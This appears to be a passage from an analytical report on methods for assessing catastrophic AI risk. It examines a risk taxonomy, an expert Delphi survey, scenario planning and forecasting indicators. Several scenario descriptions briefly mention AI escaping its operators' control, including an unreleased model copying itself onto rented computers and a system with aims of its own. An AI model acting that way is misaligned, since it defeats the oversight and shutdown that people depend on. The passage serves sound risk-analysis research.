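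The fourth condition favours sudden disasters. A gradual concentration of economic and political power in a few AI companies might do enormous damage, but it would probably be left out unless someone could show that it was irreversible, because it would give years of warning. Leaving it out makes sense for a company deciding when to halt a model's deployment, since halting one deployment would do little about a slow economic trend. But the same condition would make a general list of AI risks badly incomplete.

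### Three tests for a taxonomy

Overlapping categories, gaps in coverage, and categories at different points in the causal chain all make probability estimates less reliable, so they are worth checking for before anyone assigns probabilities. A taxonomy with all three problems can still be good for finding documents in a database.

Overlap is the easiest problem to see. In the MIT taxonomy, "weapons and cyberattacks" (a short label used by Saeri's team) covers people who use AI as a tool for mass harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons design and cyber-offence, whether the harm comes from misuse, a system's own aims or an accident. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both, yet in their supplementary material they describe the taxonomy as designed to be mutually exclusive and collectively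 exhaustive. The two statements are partly compatible, because Slattery's team filed each database entry under the single most relevant heading. The entries therefore don't overlap, but one future event could still fall under several headings.

The taxonomy does better on coverage. The team kept changing the categories until the risks fitted, which guarantees a good fit to the literature they used, so new documents are a fairer test. The team has had to add one subdomain since an earlier version, which had 23, but the nine documents of December 2025 added about 200 entries without requiring a twenty-fifth. This is modest evidence that the categories can hold the risks people currently write about. It is not evidence about risks that nobody has written about, and even for known risks Saeri's team claim only that "most" of the 1,725 fit.

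The taxonomy's biggest problem is that its categories sit at different points in the causal chain. Competitive dynamics is a cause, because companies that race one another may skip a safety test, but the race does no direct harm. Dangerous capabilities are a hazard, because they do no damage until someone or something uses them. False information is closer to a harm. The category covers AI systems that inadvertently spread falsehoods, and the damage follows when a patient or an investor acts on one.

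Competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities and weapons may all play a part in the same catastrophe. For example, a company might rush a model to market that turns out to be good at designing pathogens, and a terrorist might use it to kill a million people. This scenario would count under all three categories. If regulators had been too slow to intervene, it would also count under "governance failure", another of the 24 categories. Separate probabilities for these categories would overlap, because each category can describe a different part of the same chain of events.

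The clairvoyant test shows the same defect. Someone who knew every event up to 2030 still couldn't say whether competitive dynamics had caused a catastrophe without first asking how much the race had to contribute to count as a cause.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri's team recruited through direct invitations, nominations by colleagues, a public self-nomination form, and professional networks. They could calculate a response rate only for the first two channels, where 163 of 826 people (20%) completed the survey. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The 272 who qualified came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America. Of those who named an employer, 45% worked at universities and only 4% at companies building the most advanced models. The Commonwealth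 Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but did not influence data collection or analysis.

Each expert rated only the categories in which they claimed expertise, on average 8.4 of the 24. The number of raters per category ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Comparing the ratings of two categories therefore also compares the judgments of different groups of experts.

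The first round took place in September 2025. In October the experts saw the distribution of everyone's answers, with anonymous comments and summaries of those comments, and could revise their own answers. They did the same in November, and 214 people (79%) completed all three rounds.

For each category, the expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, according to how bad they expected the harm to be over five years. The scale gave thresholds for ten kinds of harm. Three of them show how it works:

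| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
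| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The financial column has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The catastrophic level originally began at $10 billion, but six people who tested the survey said this was too low, and the team raised the threshold without adding a level. One participant asked which level to choose for a loss in that range.

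An expert's answers for a category give an expected severity:

S = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + 4·p₄ + 5·p₅

Here p₁ to p₅ are the probabilities of the five levels. Very different forecasts can have the same average, S. An expert who is certain of substantial harm has an S of 3, and so does one who puts 50% on negligible harm and 50% on catastrophe. The formula also treats the steps between levels as equal, although going from level 1 to level 2 may add a few thousand dollars of harm and going from level 4 to level 5 adds many billions. For anyone concerned with catastrophe, the probability of the top level, p₅, is more informative than S.

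The experts answered for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no measures specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The team kept the second description short because they thought a figure such as a share of national income would pull answers towards it. They accept that experts may have imagined different policies as a result.

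### What the panel answered

These were the five categories with the highest expected severity under business as usual. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Category | Expected severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% [16.9, 26.4] | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% [12.0, 21.6] | 7% |
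| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% [15.1, 27.5] | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% [12.1, 24.8] | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% [8.9, 18.1] | Between 5% and 10% |

The top five categories are practically tied on expected severity, with only 0.05 points between first and fifth. The categories differ more in their chance of catastrophe, but the intervals for dangerous capabilities and false information still overlap. Analysts obtain these intervals by drawing many random samples from the experts' answers and seeing how much the average varies. An interval therefore measures how much the result might have differed with other experts of the same kind, but not how far the whole group might be from the truth.

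Under pragmatic mitigations, expected severity fell in every category, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% in five of the 24 categories: 12% for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for environmental harm, and 11% for inequality and unemployment and for power centralisation. It did not fall below 5% in any category.

Competitive dynamics had one of the largest drops, from 16.6% to 7%. The experts may believe that races are easy to slow down. Saeri's team also point out that a high starting figure has more room to fall, and that work on some of these risks may already be under way. Another possible explanation is the category's causal position. If companies and governments are making sensible efforts to reduce AI risks, they have to some extent stopped racing recklessly, so the second future removes part of this category by definition, which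 it doesn't do for environmental harm. One participant was suspicious of the whole comparison. The average answer in another category had moved by about five percentage points, and the participant wondered how much of that came from people's preference for round numbers.

All 272 experts could also choose up to three categories that concerned them most. They chose weapons and cyberattacks most often (26.8%), followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (both 21.6%). Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by this measure but twentieth in expected severity. The ranks may differ because in this question experts were judging risks outside their own specialities, or because they cared about something the severity scale didn't capture.

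The experts also rated vulnerability and responsibility on five-point scales. They rated AI users and the wider public as the most vulnerable, and assigned most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Among industries, information, finance and national security seemed the most exposed. The experts agreed much more at the extremes than in the middle. They reached consensus on 81% of the pairings of actor and risk that they rated "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those they rated "moderately vulnerable".

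### How far the answers moved

The paper gives no figure for how much answers changed between rounds, which is an important result of any Delphi study. To save time, the team pre-filled each person's form with their answers from the previous round, which also made it easy to leave them unchanged. Some people changed their minds, including one who raised their rating of education's vulnerability from minimal to high after reading others' comments. Others wrote that they stood by their earlier estimates.

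One expert who rated competitive dynamics changed the scores after deciding that quite severe harms "can be traced back to bad competitive dynamics". The expert had revised how much of the later damage to attribute to the race between developers, apparently without learning any new fact about the race itself.

Other comments show that experts drew this line in different places. One put 40% on catastrophe from governance failure because it leads directly to racing and unsafe deployment, which lead to dangerous systems. Another gave lack of transparency only a low chance of harm, thinking that it posed no meaningful danger to society in itself because other categories already covered its consequences. A third called interactions between AI agents a catalyst for other risks. Two people with identical expectations about the next five years could give very different probabilities if one followed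 the first approach and the other the second. Further rounds would help only if somebody noticed that they were counting differently. The organisers could have prevented the problem by telling experts at the start which approach to use.

### What the percentages can bear

Saeri's team describe their figures as averages of subjective beliefs, not calibrated real-world frequencies. They also warn that experts may have imagined different causal paths to the same threshold. The experts' comments suggest that the problem is worse than this, because the experts also disagreed about what the threshold was.

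Several comments put catastrophic financial loss at $20 billion a year. That figure is not on the scale, but it comes to $100 billion over five years, so these experts had evidently added up losses over the whole period. On that reading, ordinary crime can cause enough loss to count as catastrophic. One expert wrote that financial scams using AI already exceeded the catastrophic level, and another wrote the same of cyberattacks. A third calculated that a million software engineers who normally earn $100,000 a year would together lose $100 billion if they were out of work for a year, and objected that this could happen in a future that was going well. Someone who read "catastrophe" as a single disaster with a million deaths would have been answering a different question. The published average combines both kinds of answer and doesn't show how many experts gave each.

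The scale itself makes this more likely. It equates $100 billion with a million deaths, or $100,000 per death, so the financial threshold is much easier to reach. The scale also doesn't specify a baseline for measuring harm. One expert asked whether to count all the harm from an AI system or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. For example, a medical formula that underestimates some patients' need for a kidney may kill people, but replacing it with an expensive blood test might also kill people if those patients' insurance didn't cover the test.

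Overlap between categories also affected the answers. The false information category covers only AI systems that spread it inadvertently, and fraud has its own category, but one expert justified a high figure for false information with the cost of scams. Experts cited suicides linked to chatbots under both competitive dynamics and loss of human agency.

This is why nobody should add the percentages together. In a press release carried by GlobeNewswire (2026), the researchers warn that the probabilities aren't independent and must not be combined into an overall figure. A simplified case shows how much depends on it. Take 18 categories with a 10% chance of catastrophe each. Adding them gives 180%, which is impossible. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If all 18 were different names for the same event, it would be 10%. The study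 can't determine where between these the experts' real opinion lies, because it never asked for the chance that at least one catastrophe would occur. (Dividing a danger into more categories can also push estimates up for psychological reasons, which come later.)

An average may also misrepresent the panel. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about how much probability to give catastrophe. If 80 people on a panel of 100 said 5% and the other 20 said 87.5%, the average would be 21.5%, the same as the real figure for dangerous capabilities, but nobody on the panel would have given an estimate close to it.

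The choice of experts probably also raised the estimates. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and each rated the subjects they had chosen to work on. Saeri's team also cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good records did. They describe their results as consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but that standard would treat 20% as consistent with 2%. Forecasting tournaments have produced figures between 0.01% and 0.35% for catastrophe by 2030. These figures are hard to compare because one tournament only counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed at least 800 million people.

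The paper's conclusion is stronger than its evidence. Saeri and colleagues call 10% a reference level for comparing categories, not an objective threshold, but they then argue that many risk frameworks would find a 10% chance of catastrophe intolerable, citing guidelines for dams. Thompson makes the same comparison with nuclear power and aviation in the press release. Engineers in those fields estimate the chance of a specified failure, whereas the Delphi figures combine answers from experts who interpreted an unspecified failure in different ways. The figures are good evidence that many people who work on AI risk are deeply worried, but they give little support to the claim that any particular disaster has a probability above 10%.

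### Why anyone would rate categories

There are still sound reasons to ask experts to rate categories of risk. Earlier surveys mostly asked about the danger from AI as a whole, which doesn't help a government choose between, say, biosecurity and competition policy. Ratings can also help modellers decide which risks to model, since few could build a detailed causal account of 24 different problems first.

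Shared categories also let researchers compare experts' concerns with other information. The MIT group has linked its taxonomy to more than 1,400 incidents. With a research centre at Georgetown University, it has also mapped over 1,000 laws, standards and other documents to the same risks (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026). A reader can look for categories that worry experts but hardly appear in legislation. The group now plans to check whether AI developers and large companies are responding in proportion to the experts' concern.

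Rating broad categories also takes less of the experts' time than rating specific scenarios. For each category, an expert had up to 38 numbers to fill in: ten for the two severity distributions, 14 for the vulnerability and responsibility of seven kinds of actor, and 14 for the vulnerability of industries. Experts rated 8.4 categories on average, which makes an average of up to about 320 numbers per person. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers everything from national programmes for autonomous weapons to individuals misusing a commercial chatbot, and splitting it into five specific scenarios would have multiplied the work for that category by five. Saeri's team accepted broad categories for this reason and suggests that later studies examine the highest-priority ones in more detail.

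When ratings are used to choose categories for detailed modelling, they only have to put the categories in roughly the right order. General pessimism on the panel then matters less, because it raises all the ratings. Causal position still matters, because the rating for a cause such as competitive dynamics can include the harm from everything that follows it, while the rating for an outcome such as environmental harm includes only that harm. It would be safer to rank causes and outcomes separately and model the top categories from each group in detail.

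## Exploratory scenarios and the dispute over giving them probabilities

After a team picks a category such as "power centralisation" for detailed modelling, it must work out how the harm could come about. Exploratory scenarios help by placing several developments in one imagined world and following the consequences. Koessler and Schuett classify scenario analysis as forward reasoning, in which analysts describe a possible future and then look for risks in it. These scenarios usually lack probabilities, which many forecasters regard as a serious fault.

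The technique grew out of planning for nuclear war. After 1945 the RAND Corporation, a research body set up by the US Air Force, tried to calculate the best strategy from models and data. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) recounts that RAND's first model ignored so many variables that the resulting strategy was to send ageing bombers without bombs to overwhelm Soviet air defences. Planners had no record of a war between two nuclear powers to learn from, so Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, turned instead to invented histories to serve as "ersatz experience".

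The oil company Shell made the method famous in business in the 1970s. According to *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on automating scenario planning, Shell's scenarios ranged from one in which producer states restricted oil supplies to one in which growth continued without a crisis.

### The two-by-two matrix

Planners begin with a question and a date, then list the factors that could affect the answer. They look for critical uncertainties, meaning factors that matter a great deal and could plausibly go either way. For a two-by-two matrix, they choose two of these, take the two extremes of each, and write a story for each of the four combinations. Then, in a step called backcasting, they assume each imagined future has come about and ask what must have happened to produce it.

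In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) used the method at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington to explore what technology and security might look like in 2025. Their two uncertainties were how tense relations between the United States and China would be and how well the American AI industry would do.

| | Growing AI industry | Shrinking AI industry |
|---|---|---|
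| Rising tensions | Tense Economic-Security Balance | Domestic & Securitized |
| Falling tensions | Virtually Integrated | No scenario |

Writing the stories reveals problems that aren't apparent from the axis labels. In the top left corner, economic and security goals repeatedly conflict, and the Defense Department and the AI companies become deeply divided. In the bottom left, companies hire remote programmers around the world, so a government that uses visas to influence who works on AI loses much of its leverage.

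The CSET team left the fourth corner empty after experts told them it was unlikely, so their choice relied on a judgement of probability, although nobody put a number on it.

A matrix is quick to make and easy to remember, but it covers only two uncertainties, so it will probably miss a danger that comes from two other factors interacting. *Polyscene* criticises scenario workshops in general for considering few factors and producing three to five narratives, which leaves many other possible futures unexplored.

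### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis allows for more factors. The analyst gives each factor a few possible states, lists the combinations, and strikes out those that contradict themselves. Here is an invented example with five factors:

| Factor | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in AI | Slow | Steady | Rapid |
| The best models | One company owns them | Several companies own them | Anyone can download them |
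| Effective limits on access | None | National | International |
| Relations between great powers | Cooperation | Rivalry | War |
| AI at work | Gives advice | Works under supervision | Works unsupervised |

A scenario takes one state from each of the five rows. Each row has three states, so there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations. That is too many to read through individually, so the analyst checks pairs of states instead. Five rows make ten pairs of rows, and each pair of rows has 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of states, so there are 90 checks.

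Suppose the analyst strikes out four of the 90 pairs. If anyone can download the best models, neither national nor international limits on access can be effective, which removes two pairs. Great powers at war are unlikely to enforce a joint system of limits, which removes a third. The analyst removes the fourth after judging that slow progress would leave AI too unreliable to work unsupervised. Each pair appears in 27 combinations, because the other three factors can still take any of their states, so four pairs would remove 108 combinations if no combination contained more than one of them. Some do, so only 91 are removed and 152 remain.

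That is still too many to write up. The analyst can look for further contradictions, or choose a handful of those that remain, as different from one another as possible.

Checking pairs of states instead of whole combinations saves more effort as the problem grows. Koessler and Schuett mention work by Kilian and colleagues on the future of advanced AI, which had 14 factors with 47 possible states between them. Those states make 15,116,544 combinations but only about a thousand pairs. Kilian and colleagues used a related technique, cross-impact analysis, to estimate how the factors influence one another.

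A mistaken strike removes a whole family of futures before anyone has thought about them. The first three strikes in the example are almost matters of logic, but the fourth is an opinion about how employers behave. In one of the British government's scenarios for 2030, progress has slowed but businesses still give AI systems a good deal of autonomy. An analyst who had made the fourth strike might never have considered that scenario.

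Pairwise checks also miss contradictions that involve three factors. For example, any two of rapid AI progress, a great-power war and the production of all advanced chips in one region are compatible. But if the war cuts off that region, rapid progress may be impossible.

### Role-play and tabletop exercises

A role-play or tabletop exercise divides the parts among people with different aims, whereas in both of the methods above one group writes every character's part. The organisers describe a starting situation and assign roles, such as a minister, a company's chief executive and a foreign rival. The players choose their actions, often without knowing what the others have chosen. A facilitator decides the results, perhaps with dice, describes the new situation and sometimes adds a shock, such as a leak or an accident. After several turns everyone discusses what happened and why.

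The results of these games often surprise the organisers, because the players respond to one another instead of following a plot. In *Intelligence Rising*, a game about the development of advanced AI, teams play competing governments and technology companies. Its facilitators describe players negotiating international agreements and then struggling to maintain them. Participants can see how an agreement that everyone wanted can fail, for instance because nobody can verify that a rival is keeping to it, whereas a list of risks might include only the general entry "failure of international governance".

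An outcome that occurs in 30 of 40 games doesn't therefore have a 75% probability in the real world. The frequency depends on the facilitator's rules, the starting situation and the players, who know that their mistakes will have no consequences. But the sequence of moves may still be a good candidate for a risk scenario if someone checks afterwards that real organisations could make the same moves.

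### Scenarios for AI

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) combined workshops with morphological analysis in 2023 to produce five futures for AI in 2030, which it published in 2025 in its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. More than 70 experts took part. The team chose five critical uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, making 32 combinations. It then tested the outcomes against one another, which takes 40 pairwise checks, and kept 13 combinations. The experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

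AI changed so quickly that GO-Science rewrote all five scenarios. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) treats the displacement of workers and the adoption of AI as separate uncertainties, bringing the total to six, and scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on all of them. A score of 5 for security means systems do what their operators intend and malicious use is less frequent and less severe. A score of 5 for distribution means many companies and countries compete at the frontier.

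| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Most of the dangers in these stories already appear on lists such as the MIT AI Risk Repository, but the stories add connections between them. In Slow Burn, a fall in AI companies' share prices reduces spending on safety research, so a slowdown that sounds reassuring leaves researchers less prepared for a later breakthrough. In Open Frontier, AI is no more capable than in Slow Burn, but anyone can download strong models and remove their safeguards. Criminals and states launch frequent cyberattacks, and operators occasionally lose control of their systems.

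In the more surprising Transformation Economy scenario, AI systems are generally safe but still push British unemployment to recession levels. People without wages buy less, much of the profit goes to foreign companies, and the expected economic growth almost disappears. Because the AI systems work, an analyst going through a list of ways they can fail wouldn't arrive at this scenario.

The table also shows that no scenario describes AI that can do most remote work and often escapes its operators' control. Both futures with a capability of 3 have good security, at 4 or 5. The only future with very capable AI also has the worst security, so a reader may come to think that high capability and poor security always go together. Any five scenarios will leave gaps, because six five-point scales allow 15,625 combinations, but a team using these scenarios to find catastrophic risks would do well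 to write a sixth.

The think tank CFG also chose its scenarios for variety. Its five futures range from a new "AI winter", in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion. CFG says it selected them both for plausibility and as thought-provoking starting points.

Convergence Analysis, a research group, has used scenario planning to compare strategies for preventing an AI catastrophe. It judges each strategy against threat models, which describe how a catastrophe could happen, and "theories of victory", which describe how the world might avoid one. One of its grids combines three possible arrival dates for human-level AI with three levels of difficulty in making it safe. Most people concerned about safety would rather have 20 years to prepare than five, but if safety turns out to be easy, a delay might mostly postpone the benefits. Because the value of a delay depends on both the date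 and the difficulty, considering them separately would miss this possibility.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses scenarios to work out what a government would need to be able to do in an AI crisis. It covers four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyber attacks using AI. For each kind, it chooses three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the outcome, and looks for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. In one possible scenario, an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers. Planners would then ask who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and what law would let that agency order a shutdown.

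In the pilot, some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 government capabilities the team had rated, with no substitute for any of the 12. A government with 11 of them might therefore still fail. A risk taxonomy wouldn't show this dependence. The result is only an illustration, since the team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on its list, with at most two ratings for each.

*AI 2027* is a different kind of work from these projects, though it is often mentioned alongside them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it in April 2025 as their best guess about the next few years. It follows one fictional company in detail until 2027, when the story splits into two endings. The detail shows how two familiar risks can affect a single decision. The company finds signs that its most advanced system has aims of its own, and has to decide whether to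 stop using it while a Chinese competitor is only months behind.

A single story like this is easier to criticise than a set of sketches because it specifies dates and an order of events. But Brookings (2020) warns that planners who rely on one scenario are more likely to anchor on it. A planner who had read only *AI 2027* might prepare for a race between two countries and neglect a world like Open Frontier, in which many countries have strong models.

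### The case against probabilities

Scenario planners in the tradition of Kahn and Shell usually decline to say how likely their scenarios are. GO-Science puts such estimates outside the scope of its report. The argument for leaving out probabilities rests on several premises, and some are stronger than others.

One argument against giving scenarios probabilities is that nobody has the necessary knowledge. GO-Science distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and holds that more data or calculation can't remove deep uncertainty. Advanced AI seems to be a case of deep uncertainty because there is so little historical data.

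Forecasters reply with Kaplan's point that one-off events can have probabilities too. They also cite the results of a forecasting tournament organised by an American intelligence research agency, for which the psychologist Philip Tetlock recruited volunteers. The questions were precisely worded, such as whether the president of Tunisia would flee into exile within six months, and many concerned events with no close precedent. Scoblic and Tetlock report that the best volunteers scored 30% better than career CIA analysts who had access to secret information.

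But the same article supports the planners on long-range questions. Forecasters' predictions of events three to five years ahead become increasingly hard to tell from random guesses, and GO-Science made its first scenarios seven years before the date they describe. The premise therefore seems fairly reasonable for events of the next decade, though too strong for next year's.

Planners also fear that probabilities narrow attention to the most likely scenario. Mengesha's team gives an example from the British government's risk register. An influenza pandemic was the top risk from 2008 to 2020, and the preparations didn't allow for spread by people without symptoms, which happened with COVID-19. The assessment behind the register also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an estimated likelihood below one in 100,000 a year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting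 and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly warns against planning around comfortable futures that merely seem probable.

These failures are real, but the use of probabilities only partly caused them. The influenza planners could have given a probability to a respiratory pandemic in general and then prepared for several kinds. A likelihood cut-off is one way to use an estimate, and a government could instead multiply the likelihood by the harm, or keep a separate list of improbable disasters. Still, officials with limited time tend to start at the top of a ranking, so it is reasonable for the planners to worry about how people use the numbers, even when the numbers are sound.

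The planners' last premise is that preparation doesn't require prediction, because if a policy works in all five futures, it doesn't matter which one occurs. The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues gives this some support. It ranked government capabilities under several decision rules, including one that counted only the worst cases, and the top capabilities were nearly the same under most of the rules. If a larger study confirmed this, a government could appoint a lead agency for each kind of AI crisis without first settling how likely each one is.

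But some useful measures help only in certain futures. Page and colleagues point out that policies which work in all scenarios cost more than policies designed for one, so it is useful to know when one scenario has become much more probable than the others. Planners who treat all scenarios equally are also choosing weights. Of the 15 scenarios that the United States once used for national emergency planning, 12 concerned terrorism, so a measure that helped only against terrorism would have appeared useful in 80% of futures. Mengesha's team, who use no weights, acknowledge that the contents of a scenario library then act as weights.

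### The case for them

The forecasters' main complaint is that nobody can test a scenario that has no probability. Scoblic and Tetlock's article discusses four futures for China that RAND published in 2020, called "Triumphant", "Ascendant", "Stagnant" and "Imploding". Together they allow for almost anything, so whatever China is like in 2050, one will probably look roughly right and nobody will be able to say the analysts were mistaken.

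Planners can answer that their aim is to improve decisions, not to predict anything. An experiment could test whether scenarios do improve decisions. Researchers could randomly assign some officials to a scenario exercise and others to an ordinary briefing of the same length, then ask both groups to write a plan. Reviewers who didn't know which group had written each plan would count the serious problems it anticipated. The evidence so far doesn't clearly favour either side. *Polyscene* calls the evidence that scenario planning counters anchoring and tunnel vision "mixed", and Scoblic and Tetlock report that forecasters see no consistent evidence for its supposed benefits.

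Well-known successes are a poor substitute for experiments in judging whether scenarios improve decisions. Shell's first scenarios, from about 1970, were prescient about energy, but a small group of planners in London had written them and the company ignored them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* (2026). A scenario can be accurate without changing anyone's decision. It might also improve a decision despite being wrong, if it makes people check an assumption.

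Forecasters also complain that nobody can rank the scenarios. A government that could see China rising, falling or doing anything in between would have no idea where to spend its money. This objection is strong when a decision is expensive and suits only one future, and weak when the aim is just to find problems that deserve closer study. (Forecasters have a psychological objection as well, that vivid stories seem likelier than they are, which comes later.)

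Planners who refuse to rank their scenarios by likelihood often end up doing so implicitly. The CSET team dropped one corner of its matrix as unlikely. A 2023 UK government paper presenting the GO-Science scenarios noted that many experts considered an existential threat from AI highly unlikely. The 2026 edition gives no likelihoods for its scenarios, but in its key findings GO-Science expects a few companies to continue to dominate the frontier of AI. They don't in the Open Frontier scenario, so a careful reader will conclude that GO-Science considers that scenario less likely than some of the others, but will have no explicit estimate to dispute.

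Neither side's argument changes the fact that the GO-Science futures have no definite probabilities, however much anyone knows. GO-Science says they aren't mutually exclusive and the real future will contain elements of each. Suppose that by 2030 AI can do most remote work, unemployment is high, and control over AI systems is poor. A clairvoyant asked whether Transformation Economy had come true would have to ask how many of its details needed to match. If all of them must, the probability is practically zero, but if a general resemblance is enough, several scenarios may come true at once.

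To give the scenario a probability, someone would have to define which futures count as examples of it. They could count every future in which British unemployment exceeds 8% in any quarter of 2030, or only those in which AI also has a stated level of capability. This would leave out most of the story, but experts could then disagree about a definite event. They could also add an "other" category, as Kaplan and Garrick did, for futures that resemble none of the five scenarios.

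In Mechanical Dolphin's interview *The Only Winning Move* (2020), Peter Scoblic, who has studied both traditions, calls it hubris to think that a careful enough model can reveal the future. He also criticises planners who talk as if the future were unknowable and unconstrained.

### Indicators that forecasters can predict

Scoblic and Tetlock propose keeping the long-range scenarios and forecasting short-range events that would show which scenario is emerging. Analysts would write a cluster of precise questions for each scenario. Examples for "Triumphant China" include whether China would control the Taiwanese-held island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020, and whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. Forecasters would give each question a probability and update it as news came in.

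Intelligence agencies have long kept lists of warning signs, such as large troop movements. Forecasts have the advantage that they can change before the event happens. If good forecasters raised the chance of a Chinese takeover of the island from 10% to 20%, the American navy could respond at once. Precisely worded forecast questions also stop analysts from interpreting an ambiguous event to fit what they already believe, and a varied set of questions prevents any one event from counting for too much.

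*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends similar triggers for AI. Planners should revise scenarios that assume slow progress if AI systems could independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or had largely automated more than half of AI research. These are sensible things to watch, but they are still too vague to be forecasting questions. A system that can complete such projects might succeed half the time or nearly always, and "half of AI research" could refer to hours of work, published papers or money.

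Choosing good indicators is harder than the China examples suggest. China did not take Itu Aba in 2020, and its economy grew by about 5% in 2023, so the answer to both questions was no. Neither answer is much evidence about 2050, because both would probably have been no even if China were on its way to triumph.

An indicator is informative only if it is more likely in one scenario than in the others. Suppose analysts give a scenario a 20% chance and think that an event is twice as likely in that scenario as in the rest. The odds are 1 to 4 beforehand and 2 to 4 once the event has occurred, so the scenario's probability rises to a third. If the event had been equally likely in every scenario, the probability would have stayed at 20%. Someone has to supply the "twice as likely", and that is a judgement about the distant future of the kind that planners distrust. (Conditional trees, which come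 later, make these judgements explicit.)

### What happened when Foretell tried it

CSET's Foretell project was an early attempt to apply a simplified version of the proposal. It had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mainly graduate students in relevant subjects. The staff broke each of the three scenarios for 2025 into predictors, trends that would come before it, and found measurable quantities for each predictor. For rising tensions between the United States and China, they used trade, visas for Chinese citizens, American public opinion and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace.

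For each quantity, the staff projected the past trend forward and asked the crowd for its own forecast. They were interested in how far the two differed:

trend departure = (crowd forecast − projection) / confidence interval of the projection

The division puts different quantities on one scale, so a gap counts for less if the quantity has always been erratic. The staff then set the sign so that a positive result supports the predictor. For 2021, the crowd expected US–China trade of $505 billion, $142 billion below the projection. The interval was $156 billion, so the departure was about 0.9 in the direction of rising tensions. The departures for the other three measures of tension were 1.1, 0.5 and 0, and the average of all four was 0.6.

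These were the results for the five predictors. "For" means that the crowd's forecast pointed towards a scenario, and "against" that it pointed away.

| Predictor | Trend departure | Tense Economic-Security Balance | Virtually Integrated | Domestic & Securitized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising US–China tensions | 0.6 | For | Against | For |
| Rising defence investment in AI | 0.2 | For | Against | For |
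| Rising commercial investment in AI | 0.2 | For | For | Against |
| Rising skilled migration | −0.3 | Not used | Against | For |
| Growth in remote technology work | 5.2 | Not used | For | Against |

Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were the most likely, and that commercial investment pointed slightly towards Tense Economic-Security Balance. They described the findings as preliminary. They declined to combine the predictors into a score for each scenario, because that would magnify any errors in how they chose and weighted the predictors.

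Their own figures show how large those errors could be. If each departure counts for or against a scenario according to its size, Virtually Integrated scores 4.3, Tense Economic-Security Balance scores 1.0, and Domestic & Securitized scores −4.3. Virtually Integrated comes first even though the team considered it least likely, and nearly all of its score comes from one measure, advertised jobs for remote software engineers, which had risen sharply during the pandemic. If only the direction of each predictor counts, Tense Economic-Security Balance comes first, with all three predictors in its favour. The crowd's forecasts are the same in both calculations, so the ranking depends on the analysts' weights, which nobody had asked the crowd about.

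Some of the forecasts can now be checked against what happened. American trade in goods with China, one of the two measures that contributed most to the score for rising tensions, reached about $657 billion in 2021. The simple projection of the trend, $647 billion, was much closer than the crowd's forecast, which was about $150 billion too low.

By 2025 tensions had nevertheless risen and the AI industry was booming, the corner of the matrix that the team's commercial investment data had slightly favoured. But a random guess among the three scenarios would have been right a third of the time. A better test would follow dozens of scenario sets, with indicators and weights fixed in advance, and compare the resulting rankings with those of experts who had seen only the stories.

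## Hazard analysis that works through a system part by part

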